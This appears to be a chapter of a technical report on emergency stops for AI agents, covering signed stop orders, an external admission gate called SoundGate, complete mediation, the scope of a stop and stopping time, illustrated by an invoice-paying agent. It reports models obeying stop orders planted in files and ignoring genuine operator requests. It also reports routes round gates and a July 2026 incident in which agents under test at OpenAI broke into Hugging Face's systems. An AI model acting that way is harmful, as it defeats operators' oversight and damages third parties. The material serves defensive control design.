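Instructions alone produced the improvement, and training might produce more. But a model that quits on its own initiative is using its judgement, and the emergency stop exists partly for cases where that judgement is wrong. It therefore makes sense to impose the stop first and treat the model's cooperation as a bonus.

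### Orders from strangers

An agent that obeys stop orders more readily is also easier for a stranger to stop. A competitor could halt a company's sales agent, and a thief could halt an agent that monitors for theft. Biyani and colleagues tested this by planting a false order, presented as coming from a human overseer, in files and query results that the agent read while working. They also measured how often the models ignored genuine requests, with and without a signature to check. All the figures in the table come from the same programming benchmark.

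| Model | Ignored a genuine request, no signature | Ignored a genuine request, signature available | Obeyed a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 of 32 |

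Without signatures, the models mostly either obeyed people who had no authority over them or ignored their operators. Gemini obeyed nearly everybody, and Qwen ignored its operator almost half the time. Fable 5's refusals look like caution, since they disappeared once it could verify who was asking. DeepSeek was the only model that did not improve with signatures.

Munirathinam's halt notice has the same weakness. The harness in that experiment stopped whenever a tool result contained a fixed line of text, so anyone who could write to a file the agent was going to read could have triggered a stop. A system needs to verify the sender of an imposed stop just as much as the sender of a requested one.

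Emergency stop buttons on machines work without an identity check. ISO's first edition requires the button to be easy to use for the operator "and others who may need to operate it", and factory walls keep out most other people. On an escalator, as Perez observes, anyone present may press the button, even though an unwarranted stop can injure riders. No physical barrier limits who can reach a stop address on the internet, but requiring a password would add a second action and delay the stop.

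The company can avoid the delay by checking identity before an emergency. When an employee logs in at the start of a shift, the stop panel receives a secret key. A single press then sends a signed order, and ordinary code checks the signature in a fraction of a second. The order should name the run and the time, or somebody could record it and send it again later. The login must last the whole shift, because an operator who has to log in again can't stop the agent with the single action that ISO requires.

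The model should have no part in this check. Biyani and colleagues let the model decide whether to request verification. In 39% of the failures on the benchmark in the table, the model remarked that the request looked suspicious, but it had rarely used the tool that would have settled the question.

How strictly the agent should check stop orders depends on the harm each mistake could do. A false stop delays forty invoices a minute, whereas after a missed one the agent may pay forty forged invoices a minute, so the company can give a stop key to everyone in the accounts department. It could even let an order with an expired key hold new payments for a few minutes while somebody telephones the sender, if the order comes from inside the company's network. If the agent accepted such orders from anywhere on the internet, a stranger could keep it idle all day by repeating them.

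## An admission gate outside the agent

A signed stop order has no effect until some component acts on it. That component is best placed where the agent's actions leave the company's systems, because a payment that the model has only drafted has not yet moved any money.

An admission gate is a component outside the agent that must approve each side effect before it happens. Khan, who measured how agent frameworks let actions through after a stop, built one called SoundGate.

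### Three ways to handle parallel actions

Khan argues that a system has only three options when one action waits for approval while others run beside it. His argument rests on two assumptions:

- Several branches of one round of work can run at the same time, and each can commit its side effects without waiting for the others.
- An approval request suspends only its own branch, and nobody can answer it until the round is over and control has returned to the program that called the agent.

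Suppose one branch asks for approval of a payment while another e-mails the supplier. The e-mail can reach its commit point before anyone has answered, because the answer can't arrive during the round. Either something delays the e-mail until the decision or nothing does, which leads to three cases:

1. **Leak.** Nothing delays the e-mail, so it goes out during the approval pause.
2. **Serialise.** The round's own schedule delays the e-mail. The schedule then has to delay every other branch that has a side effect, so these branches no longer run in parallel with the approval.
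3. **Submit.** A component that does not follow the round's schedule holds the e-mail and releases it only after the decision. This component is an admission point.

Khan describes this as a map of the possible designs, not a proof that any of them is impossible. Serialising is a legitimate choice, although none of the six frameworks he tested does it. The agent supplied with the τ-bench tasks does something similar by keeping only the first tool call of each turn. Serialising is slower, since four independent two-second actions take eight seconds in sequence and two in parallel. The argument also doesn't hold if its assumptions are false. The first assumption would be false, for example, if a framework stored all side effects until the end of a round.

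Even an agent that does one thing at a time needs an admission point, which checks for an emergency stop before each action goes out. The operator can press the button at any moment, including just before the next action starts. Running actions one at a time limits the damage to that one action, but the check is still needed to block it.

### Inside or outside the framework

The framework's developers could build the admission check into the code that calls the tools, so that every user gets it without running another program. In Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, an administrator can check changes with rules that Kubernetes runs itself or with a separate program called an admission webhook. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends the built-in rules where possible, since they avoid the overhead of running a webhook server.

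A framework can also end work that has become pointless. According to an answer on LangChain's forum, *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, an approval pause in LangGraph never aborts a parallel branch, but an error raised in one branch cancels the others. Cancelling them saves computing time, but it is not a reliable stop because Python can't interrupt a tool running on a worker thread.

The main argument for putting the gate outside the framework is that the framework's scheduler failed in Khan's tests, and a check built into it may inherit its faults. A repair inside the framework also has to keep working after every update, and a company that uses three frameworks needs a separate repair for each, while one outside gate can serve all three.

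*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from research on agents that follow hostile instructions. Checks inside a framework require a modified harness, which excludes closed-source agents. They also cover only the tools that the agent declares. If the agent writes and runs a script, the script can contact the bank without calling any of those tools. KAIROS therefore runs the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and checks the file and network operations that cross the machine's boundary, whether they come from a tool call or a script.

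For an emergency stop, the gate is better placed outside the agent's process. A check that shares the agent's process may fail if the process hangs or the agent tampers with the check, and an operator is likely to need the emergency stop in those situations. SoundGate normally runs as a separate process. Khan also provides an embedded version, which is faster but lacks this isolation.

### How SoundGate decides

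Each tool that has side effects gets a wrapper, a short piece of code that asks the gate for permission before the tool acts. The request names the run and the action's idempotency key, and it states whether the action needs human approval. SoundGate then goes through five steps in a fixed order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released an action with this run and key, refuse the new one as a duplicate.
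3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, record the action as released and release it.

The gate first checks the fence, the lasting record that somebody has stopped the run. Because this check comes first, the gate blocks a stopped run's actions even if they have a fresh key or an approval. Cancelling a run also drops every action that the gate was holding for it, and later approvals have no effect.

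SoundGate identifies each action by both its run and its key. If it used the key alone, rejecting a refund in one run could block an unrelated refund in another run that used the same key. A hold affects only the submitted action, so other branches can keep reading invoices. If nobody decides, the action stays on hold, but Khan shows that a separate timer can send a rejection after a set period.

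#### A late payment from worker A

In the invoice example, worker A had not yet sent its payment when the employee pressed the button. Suppose its payment tool runs on a worker thread and the four workers belong to one run. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Time after the stop reaches the gate | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The gate records the fence | Actions on hold for this run lapse |
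| 0.4 seconds | Worker A's thread submits the payment | The gate refuses it at the first step |
| 0.5 seconds | The wrapper receives the refusal | The tool never contacts the bank |
| 2.5 seconds | Retry logic submits the payment with a new key | The gate refuses it because the fence covers the whole run |
| 1 hour | A colleague approves the payment on an old screen | Nothing happens |

The thread has kept running throughout, but the supplier has received no money. Without the gate, this payment would have been an orphaned action.

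The fence also blocks harmless actions from the same run, including worker C's missing ledger entry. SoundGate's cancellation is therefore closer to a category 0 stop than a category 1 stop. To complete the ledger, the clean-up component should submit the entry under its own run identifier, which the operator has not cancelled.

#### Why the tool waits for the gate

The design may seem circular. The gate exists because actions don't wait for the framework's pause, so a reader could reasonably ask why they would wait for the gate.

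The pause is part of the scheduler, which determines when each tool starts. The gate relies on a wrapper in the tool itself, which waits for a release before contacting the bank. If a faulty scheduler starts a tool too early or fails to end it, the tool still waits for a release. This protection covers only tools that have a wrapper.

#### Actions the gate has released

The gate cannot recall an action after releasing it. If worker A submits its payment just before the cancellation arrives, the gate lets it through. Then, as with worker B's payment, only the bank may be able to stop it.

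SoundGate handles requests one at a time, so every submission comes either before or after the stop. But the tool contacts the bank some time after the release, and a stop during this gap comes too late. tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog, recommends that a tool prepare its side effect first and check that it still has authorisation just before committing. The second check shortens the gap, but it requires designing every tool in two stages.

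The gate's records make the stop report more precise. If every action has to pass through the gate, an action it never released is definitely "not done", and only released actions without a reply are "unknown".

### Complete mediation

The gate can stop only the actions that reach it, so every side effect must pass through it. This condition is called complete mediation, and Saltzer and Schroeder made it one of their design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). *CONTINUITY* (2026), which describes a system of signed permits for agents' actions, demonstrates a violation with a test program that includes a direct path around the checks. An action on that path takes effect even though every check on the normal path works correctly.

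Designers can easily overlook a route around the gate. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, built a gate into an experimental operating system and at first reported that it covered all 123 paths from an agent to the system. A rebuilt test now lists 59 paths, six of which reach protected resources without passing the gate, and Son has withdrawn the original claim.

Khan describes several ways to secure complete mediation, each with its own gaps.

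| Method | How it works | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Wrappers | Each tool asks the gate before it acts | Any tool that a developer forgets to wrap |
| Automatic code check | A program searches the source code for direct calls to known risky functions | Calls that the software assembles while running, and code inside other companies' packages |
| Network isolation | The tools run on a closed network where they can reach only the gate | Shared files, shared memory and messages between programs on the same machine |
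| Operating-system rule for connections | The system refuses connections to any address except the gate's | The same local routes |
| Operating-system rule for files and local messages | The system refuses writes outside a permitted folder and blocks local channels | Channels that the rule omits, and tools that exploit a flaw in the operating system |

A company can combine these methods. The first two depend on the developers' care, while the operating system enforces the other three. Khan tested the local routes using a tool without a wrapper. The tool got out through a file, a local connection and shared memory when there was no rule, but the active rule blocked all three routes. He implemented these measures only on Linux, so companies on other operating systems need an equivalent.

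#### A forgotten tool

The choice of method matters most when a developer forgets to wrap a tool. Suppose the invoice agent gets a new tool for urgent payments that has no wrapper. If the company relies on wrappers alone, the tool works normally, and the mistake may come to light only when an urgent payment goes out after a stop. On an isolated network, the tool fails with an error message the first time the agent uses it. The developer then has to repair the tool, but that is much better than not knowing that the stop doesn't cover it.

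The wrapper is short, 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript. Finding every tool that needs one is more work. Models can add to that work by calling tools that do not exist, as Llama 3.3 did in 117 of 1,000 runs in Khan's tests. Most harnesses would presumably return an error, but a harness that passes unknown names to a general-purpose command runner gives those calls a way around the gate.

An isolated tool can reach only the gate, not the bank, so a program on the gate's side has to hold the bank credential and send each released payment. This is safer anyway, because the agent then has no credential to misuse. It also lets that program check the fence again immediately before sending.

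The agent still needs a connection to its model, which often runs on another company's servers. Hempel and colleagues treat this connection as part of the agent's interior and assume that the model's provider does not cooperate with an attacker. A company that cannot accept this assumption would have to run the model inside the isolated environment.

#### Gates that make judgements

Some gates also assess whether an action is a good idea. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts the requests a running tool makes to the operating system. It uses a list to decide familiar requests and a language model to assess whether each of the others is necessary and safe. It then reuses these answers for the rest of the run. If an operator could stop such a run, the gate would have to check the fence before reusing any stored permission. Otherwise, an answer from before the stop could let an action through afterwards.

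KAIROS can hold a doubtful action while the agent continues on a temporary copy of its files, then decide whether to allow it based on what the agent did next. In one example, external content leads an agent to install a small program that runs whenever somebody saves a version of the code. The installation looks harmless, but the program later tries to send out a secret key, and KAIROS then discards the program.

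An admission gate that decides which actions to allow can prevent harm before anyone presses a button. For an emergency stop, the operator has already decided to stop the run, so the gate only has to check whether that run is on the list of stopped runs.

### How well SoundGate works

SoundGate, an admission gate outside the agent, let no action through during the approval pauses in Khan's 1,200 live runs. Only the 215 runs in which an action got through without the gate are informative, because in the others the model never proposed the dangerous combination and there was nothing to block.

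If 215 independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 1.4%. The gate also held all 121 refunds that hidden instructions had led the models to propose.

These experiments tested approval pauses. Khan's scripted tests are more relevant to an emergency stop. He cancelled runs on all six frameworks while a tool was still working, and each time the gate rejected the action that the tool submitted afterwards. Five repetitions on each framework gave the same results.

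Khan also tested whether the gate harms legitimate work by having GPT-4o attempt the same 20 shop tasks from τ-bench with and without it. The gate released all 20 changes that the model submitted and added about 1 millisecond to each. The outcome differed on eight tasks, and the gated run did better on three of them. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models, which is plausible because the gate refused nothing. But 20 tasks are too few to rule out a small drop in task success. The gate also approved every change automatically, so the test did not include the delay of waiting for a person.

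#### Proofs about a model and tests of the code

Khan's proofs are about a mathematical model of the gate's possible states and the changes between them. The program that companies would run is written separately, in Rust, and he checked it in a different way.

| Check | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the safety rules when requests arrive one at a time | Model | Proved |
| Search through all possible orders of requests, for a few runs and keys | Model | No violation in 74.8 million states |
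| Proof for any number of runs and keys | Model | Proved |
| Comparison with the model over 12 million random operations | Running code | No difference |
| Search through all the ways in which two threads can interleave, in three small scenarios | Running code | No failure |

A proof about the model covers every case the model describes, but the code can still contain mistakes. Tests can find these mistakes only in the cases they try. Khan counts the comparison over 12 million operations as evidence, but not proof, that the code follows the model.

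Random tests of the code revealed that when a program resubmitted a held action and marked it as needing no approval, the gate released the action but left the original on hold. A later approval would have released it a second time, which in the invoice company could have paid a supplier twice. The search through the model revealed that a late rejection caused the gate to record the same action as both released and rejected. Khan corrected both defects.

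He also inserted five errors into the code to check whether his tests would detect them. The comparison with the model detected four. The search through thread orders detected the fifth, which could cause trouble only when an approval and a cancellation arrived at the same time. This is useful evidence for an emergency stop, which may well arrive while somebody is approving an action.

*Agenra* (2026) leaves a smaller gap between the proof and the running program. Its gate is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the functions that run are the ones its developers proved correct. The proof does not cover the Python code that passes requests to those functions or the judgement of the people who approve actions.

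All the evidence for SoundGate comes from a preprint by a single author, who designed both the gate and its tests. A company that adopts it should repeat the cancellation tests with its own tools.

#### Speed

SoundGate's fastest operation is refusing an action from a cancelled run, which takes about 36 nanoseconds. Nearly all the delay comes from the round trip to the gate, which takes about 0.05 milliseconds on a single machine.

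A gate that keeps its records only in memory would lose its record of a stop if it crashed. SoundGate can write each decision to disk before answering, which raises the typical delay to between 7 and 11 milliseconds. In this mode it handled about 12,000 requests a second from 128 programs at once and 124 a second from a single program, well above the two a second that the four invoice workers need.

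Like Khan's design, KAIROS adds only a short delay, about 1.2 milliseconds per network request. Neither gate slows an agent noticeably, because a model takes seconds to choose its next step.

### When the gate is down

If a wrapper can't reach the gate, it has to refuse the action. Otherwise a crash would disable the emergency stop, and someone could bypass it deliberately by crashing the gate. Khan tested this with the gate left off in one trial and killed mid-session in another, and the wrapper refused the next action both times. The fuel valve that a spring closes when the current fails works on the same principle.

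Refusing actions while the gate is down makes it a single point of failure for all the company's agents. At forty invoices a minute, an hour-long outage leaves 2,400 invoices unpaid. An outage can also leave work half done. If the gate fails just after worker C pays an invoice, the ledger entry can't go through, and somebody may pay the invoice again.

Kubernetes also rejects a change by default when the webhook that should check it does not respond. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* retells Jetstack's account of an outage that this rule caused. An automatic repair restarted the servers running the webhook. While the webhook was down, Kubernetes rejected every change that needed its approval, including those needed to restart it. The Kubernetes project therefore advises administrators to exempt a webhook's own components from its checks. An admission gate for agents needs the same exemption,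 and agents must be unable to use the exempted route.

After an outage in June 2025, Google made the opposite choice for Service Control, the system that checks requests to its cloud services. In an incident report that the company Ventrata reprinted on its status page, Google promised to change the system so that it would let requests through if a check failed. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, policy data with blank fields had made Service Control crash repeatedly, and the outage affected OpenAI, Shopify and many other companies.

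Letting requests through when the check is down is reasonable for the quota checks in that outage, because Google loses little if some customers exceed their quotas for an hour. The Kubernetes documentation likewise suggests letting changes through when a webhook that only adjusts settings is down, provided that a later check examines the result. The same policy would be wrong for an agent that pays invoices, because a later check can't reverse a payment.

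The company should therefore set the rule for each type of action. Payments, e-mails and deletions should wait whenever the gate is unreachable. Reading an invoice or checking a payment's status with the bank changes nothing, so these actions need not pass through the gate. The agent could write a note in an internal log without permission if the harness keeps a list of such notes for somebody to check afterwards.

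Running several copies of the gate makes outages rarer. In a single demonstration, Khan ran three copies that had to agree on each decision, then killed the leading one. Another copy took over within 1.9 seconds and still refused to release an action that had already been released. With an artificial network delay of 10 milliseconds per round trip, a request to the copies took about 21.5 milliseconds, which is very little time for a payment.

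Extra copies don't help against a fault they all share, such as the blank fields that Google's system read from its data stores in every region. The company running the agent therefore needs a way to pay urgent invoices while every copy is down. An employee can do this by hand on the bank's website, with a personal login that no agent can use.

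## Which agents, jobs and services one stop reaches

An admission gate can refuse the actions of a stopped run, but the run may have started other agents or left jobs on other computers, and these can act under their own names. Every stop therefore needs a defined scope, which is the set of agents, jobs and services that one command reaches. Similarly, a factory worker who presses one of several red stop buttons has to know which machines it stops.

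### The span of control

ISO calls the section of machinery that an emergency stop device controls its "span of control". By default, this is the whole machine. A designer may divide an installation into several spans if stopping all linked machinery could create new hazards or hold up production unnecessarily. Each span can cover part of a machine, a whole machine or a group of machines, and spans may overlap.

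The standard gives five criteria for drawing the boundaries, and each suggests a question for the invoice company.

| Criterion for machines | Question for the invoice company |
|---|---|
| The layout of the machine and the area that is visible | Which agents appear on the screen beside the button? |
| Whether people can recognise a hazard, for example by sight, noise or smell | Would the person at this screen notice a wrong payment? |
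| Safety implications for the production process | Does stopping payments leave another agent's work half done? |
| Foreseeable exposure to hazards | Whose money and data can these agents reach? |
| Possible adjacent hazards | Which other agents use the same supplier list or credential? |

People must also be able to tell what each stop device stops. ISO suggests showing this with a pictogram or by the device's position, and advises against requiring people to read instructions or already know the plant. A stop button inside the invoice agent's own panel comes close to this, unlike a general menu in which the operator has to type the agent's name.

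The standard's definition uses the term "predetermined section", which suits a machine such as a press, whose parts stay the same from day to day. An agent may start six helpers within a minute, so its designer can't list the parts in advance. The designer can instead set a rule, such as "this agent and everything it has started", which the software uses to work out the list when somebody presses the stop button.

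### What a run leaves outside its process

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what can carry a run's authority after its process has ended. The table adapts that list and adds deployed code.

| Leftover | Example | What the stop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent | A helper that e-mails suppliers about missing invoices | Stop it and whatever it has started |
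| Queued message | A payment request waiting for another program | Delete it or make the other program refuse it |
| Scheduled job | A batch of reminders due on Monday | Cancel it at the service that holds it |
| Webhook, an address that a service calls when something happens | A supplier's website starts a new worker whenever it issues an invoice | Withdraw the address or refuse the calls |
| Copied credential | A helper's own key, derived from the agent's | Revoke the copy as well |
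| Deployed code | A payment form that the agent has put on the company's website | Disable it or restore the previous version |

Deployed code is probably the hardest of these to stop, because customers may already depend on it and switching it off can itself do harm. The company should have the previous version ready to restore before it lets an agent deploy anything.

Zhu and Wang give an example of a run whose work can continue after it appears to have stopped. The run puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the run's token and sees its process end. All three steps succeed, but the queue has already accepted the message, and a remote worker can still use it to turn the reservation into a final purchase.

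This kind of late action was tested in a small suite of programs without real providers. It went through in two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that only withdrew the original authority. When the receiving end also had a fence, it rejected the action, even after a restart. The tests are too artificial to show how often the problem occurs, but they show why the stop has to reach the receiving end.

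### A record of descent

To find what is still running, a stop function needs a record of which run started what. *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that create other agents, keeps this record in the agents' names. Only the harness can create a child agent, and it places the child's name under its parent's, like a file in a folder. Searching under an agent's name then finds all its descendants, and retiring the agent retires them too. The harness can also limit a parent to children that end when the call that started them returns, so none can outlive the task.

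Names work well for agents inside one harness. A job at an outside service needs a fuller entry:

- the run that created it, and the first run in that line of descent
- the service that holds it and the identifier it has there
- the credential under which it acts
- the time at which it expires
- the person or program that can cancel it

The harness should write the entry before it creates the job. If it crashes between the two steps, the record lists a job that doesn't exist, which wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. If it created the job first, a crash could leave a job that nobody knows about. The admission gate is a good place to keep the record because scheduling a job and deploying code are side effects that have to pass through it. However, the record will be missing anything created by a route around the gate.

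The gate also has to use the record when it decides whether to let an action through. Suppose the operator stops run 12, which has started three helpers, each of which has started three more. If the twelve helpers submit their actions only under their own run numbers, a fence on run 12 lets them all through. The same fence stops all thirteen runs if every request also carries the number of the first run in its chain.

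Credentials can help a stop reach child agents even without a complete record. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an earlier scheme in which a child's credential stays valid only while its parent keeps proving that it is running. If the parent had to provide proof every 30 seconds, a child would lose its authority about 30 seconds after the parent stopped, as long as their clocks agreed. This would help in a case from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), in which somebody terminates a supervising agent and its sub-agents carry on unseen. However, a parent's crash would also stop its children's work.

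Even a good record may list things that the stop can't reach. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture that marks all descendants as invalid, reports those it could not contact and records the remaining exposure. Zhu and Wang similarly allow three results: the authority has ended everywhere, something is still active, or the evidence is insufficient. If the evidence is insufficient, waiting is never enough to conclude that the authority has ended everywhere.

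Asking each service whether it has any work left isn't enough. One service may correctly report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another may correctly report an empty incoming queue just before that message arrives, so the message is missed. The stop therefore has to match every message sent with one received.

### Agents that work for several others

A family tree of agents is too simple a guide to what a stop should reach when two departments share an agent. Suppose one agent sends letters for both accounts and purchasing. If a stop in accounts shuts down everything below it, purchasing can't send letters either. If the stop leaves the shared agent running, the letters that accounts ordered may still go out.

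Zhu and Wang's solution is to record, for each agent, the smallest sets of authorisations that would be enough for it to work. Let *A* stand for the authorisation from accounts and *B* for the one from purchasing. An agent that can work with either one has the sets {*A*} and {*B*}. A stop on *A* deletes every set that contains *A*, which leaves {*B*}, so the agent may continue once it has formally switched to *B*. Without that switch, unfinished work for accounts could go ahead under purchasing's authorisation. An agent that needs both has only the set {*A*, *B*}, which the same stop deletes, so the agent has to halt.

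*VERA* (2026), a proposal for workflows that cross company boundaries, likewise requires a stop to specify which delegation it withdraws. It points out that several stops together can have a different effect from their separate effects combined. Stopping only *A* or only *B* leaves the letter-writing agent running, but stopping both must halt it. Software that worked out each stop separately and combined the results would leave the agent running.

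An emergency stop in accounts can halt that department's letters alone only if the shared agent can identify which department each letter comes from. Otherwise, the stop should halt all the agent's letters until someone has sorted them, because delaying an order from purchasing does less harm than sending a letter that confirms a forged invoice.

### From a single action to a data centre

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. Only other businesses can stop anything outside that account.

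| Level | Who can stop it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| One action | The invoice company, at its gate | Nothing |
| One session or run | The invoice company | The other invoices in that run |
| One agent | The invoice company | All automatic invoice payments |
| One customer | The company's administrator or the model's provider | The company's other agents, including payroll |
| One provider | The model's provider | The agents of all its customers |
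| One data centre | The operator of the building | Unrelated programs belonging to many businesses |

In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis published by the research centre CSET, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji call the party with technical control over a stop its "intervention owner". This need not be the system's developer. They also note that each level offers narrow and broad measures. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader measures tend to cause more collateral damage.

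A stop at a higher level doesn't necessarily stop everything below it. If the provider withdraws the model, the invoice agent can't propose new payments, but its scheduled reminders still go out on Monday. Perez makes the same point about authority: the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each halt only part of such a system.

Feldgoise and colleagues recommend choosing the least disruptive measure that will end the incident. Whoever orders the stop would have to find out where the incident comes from, who owns the right measure, how to reach them and how to check that it worked. A government official can reasonably be asked to do this, but an employee who sees forged invoices going through can't answer all these questions before ordering a stop. The company should answer as many as it can beforehand and keep a list of owners and their telephone numbers.

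A stop can also be too broad because the operator lacks the records to make it narrower. On 12 June 2026, according to Perez, the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July. An agent company that can't tell which customer a run belongs to would similarly have to choose between stopping every customer's runs and stopping none.

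### What the railway adds

Stopping one agent affects the agents that exchange work with it, even if they are outside the scope of the stop. Perez uses the railway as the model for such a networked stop. Trains share a track, and signals let only one at a time into each stretch of line, so a train that stops blocks the one behind it.

In 1898, the Metropolitan Railway's rules required the guard of a stalled train to go back along the line, normally for at least three-quarters of a mile, and place detonators on the rails. These small charges exploded under the next train's wheels, and its driver then had to stop. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat that as a danger signal. Later crews could clip a wire across both rails, which made the signalling system mark the section as occupied and automatically turn its signals to danger.

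When the invoice agent is stopped, a purchasing agent that gets no answer may resend its invoices every few seconds or send them to another agent that can pay. The stop should therefore set a shared status that other harnesses check before they hand over work, as the clip does for approaching trains. A harness that can't read the status should hold the work and not look for another way to get the invoice paid.

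Railways also show that people outside the control room need a response when they raise an alarm. On current trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who may continue to a place where people can get out safely. At Holland Park in London in 2013, about thirteen passengers climbed down onto the track after pulling the alarm in a smoke-filled carriage and seeing no response. A supplier who receives strange e-mails from the invoice agent likewise needs somewhere to report them and a prompt acknowledgement, even if only the company can stop the agent.

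### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two companies stopped different parts of the activity at different times. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date | Company | What the stop reached |
|---|---|---|
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | The intruder's access to its own systems |
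| 19 to 20 July | OpenAI | Active runs of the evaluation, then all new ones |
| By 23 July | OpenAI | All known work with the family of internal models involved |
| 25 July | OpenAI | Training and use of the main model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI | One more saved version from the same family, found late |

Hugging Face stopped an intrusion by agents without knowing whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that it had closed the points of entry, revoked credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, but still could not name the model behind the attack. It could take these steps because it controlled the systems under attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the intrusion two days after detecting it. But Hugging Face could not shut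 down the source of the attack, and OpenAI still had runs of the same evaluation active on 19 July.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the evaluation, and it began stopping the runs that day without knowing they were connected to the incident Hugging Face had disclosed. The link emerged on 20 July. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found and learned that they were already revoked. Attribution took nine days from the first break-in on 11 July and depended on the two companies sharing information.

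OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to stop the evaluation. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, an alert led its responders to the same evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Ending the runs did not remove what the models had created, so in the first hours of 20 July OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of software containers and deleted 22 administrator accounts. The late discovery on 29 July shows that a developer also needs a record of which models were derived from which, so that whoever stops one version can find the related ones.

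A record of which run started which would not have been enough here, because agents in separate runs, none of which had started the others, were in contact through a shared internal server. The record should also show which servers and credentials each run uses, so that responders can find runs that may have influenced one another. OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations by type of work, type of agent or task, which would let a single order stop runs that have no common parent.

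### Too narrow or too broad

Suppose the employee at the invoice company sees worker B pay a forged invoice and stops only that worker. If the fault is in instructions that all four workers share, the other three keep paying thirty invoices a minute. Suspending the company's whole account would also stop payroll, so the operator might hesitate to press the button, as with a shared bank credential.

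ISO's default of stopping the whole machine suggests a reasonable middle course, which is to stop the agent and everything it has started. All four workers and their helpers would halt, and payroll would continue. A designer could offer a smaller scope only after showing that the parts are separate, with no shared instructions, credentials or queues. The July incident shows the risk of assuming this separation, since OpenAI had meant its runs to be isolated from one another.

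The company also needs a second button for when nobody knows which agent is at fault. It could hold every agent's payments while leaving a tested manual route for wages. Staff could then release agents one by one as they used the record of descent to clear them. A broad stop suits payments because most of them can wait. But it could spoil the stock if it halted an agent that keeps a warehouse's freezers cold, so the designer should give that agent a separate span and a simple thermostat that takes over when the agent halts.

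## How long a stop takes, and what happens meanwhile

Even a stop with the right scope takes time, and the agents keep working until it takes effect. Machine builders allow for this delay when they place safety sensors. If a press takes a fifth of a second to stop, the light curtain that triggers its protective stop must be far enough away that no hand can reach the press in that time.

### How machine builders turn time into distance

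The 2010 edition of ISO 13855, ISO's standard on positioning safeguards, calculates the distance as follows:

*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *C*

- *S* is the minimum distance in millimetres between the safeguard and the hazard zone.
- *K* is the speed at which a person or hand approaches, in millimetres per second. For light curtains that can detect a hand, it is 2,000. If the result exceeds 500 millimetres, the designer may repeat the calculation with 1,600, but *S* must then be at least 500.
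- *T* is the time in seconds from the moment the safeguard detects somebody until the hazardous function ends. It is the sum of the safeguard's reaction time *t*₁ and the machine's stopping time *t*₂.
- *C* is the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand can get past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts. For these light curtains, *C* = 8 × (*d* − 14), but never less than zero, where *d* is the curtain's detection capability in millimetres.

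Suppose a light curtain has a detection capability of 30 millimetres and the whole system stops in 0.15 seconds. The required distance is then 2,000 × 0.15 + 8 × 16 = 428 millimetres. If a worn brake doubles the stopping time to 0.3 seconds, the required distance rises to 608 millimetres, even at the lower approach speed, and a curtain installed at 428 millimetres is 180 millimetres too close. ISO therefore recommends regular checks or brake monitoring where the stopping time can increase with age.

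ISO replaced this edition in November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula as *S* = (*K* × *T*) + *DDS* + *Z*. *DDS* replaces *C*, and *Z* is a supplement for factors such as measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes. Engineers who measure *T* must use the highest of ten results. This rule is sensible for software too, because an average would hide the slowest stops.

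The 2010 edition does not apply to machines with unpredictable stopping performance. An agent falls into this category if its stop depends on an outside service with no guaranteed maximum delay. The formula also leaves out human decision time, because a light curtain triggers the stop automatically. With a stop button, the person may take much longer than the equipment.

### An estimate for software

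No standard gives a comparable formula for agents. The following one is a synthesis that applies the same reasoning to actions instead of millimetres:

actions after the fault ≈ rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time) + actions in flight

Propagation time is the time the stop command takes to reach every worker. The rate includes only completed actions, so the formula adds those still in flight at the end. In the invoice example, the four workers complete two actions a second and can each have one action in flight. Suppose the employee has other work to do and does not watch the screen constantly.

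| Phase | Duration | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| The employee notices the wrong payments | 35 seconds | 70 |
| The employee decides to press the button | 20 seconds | 40 |
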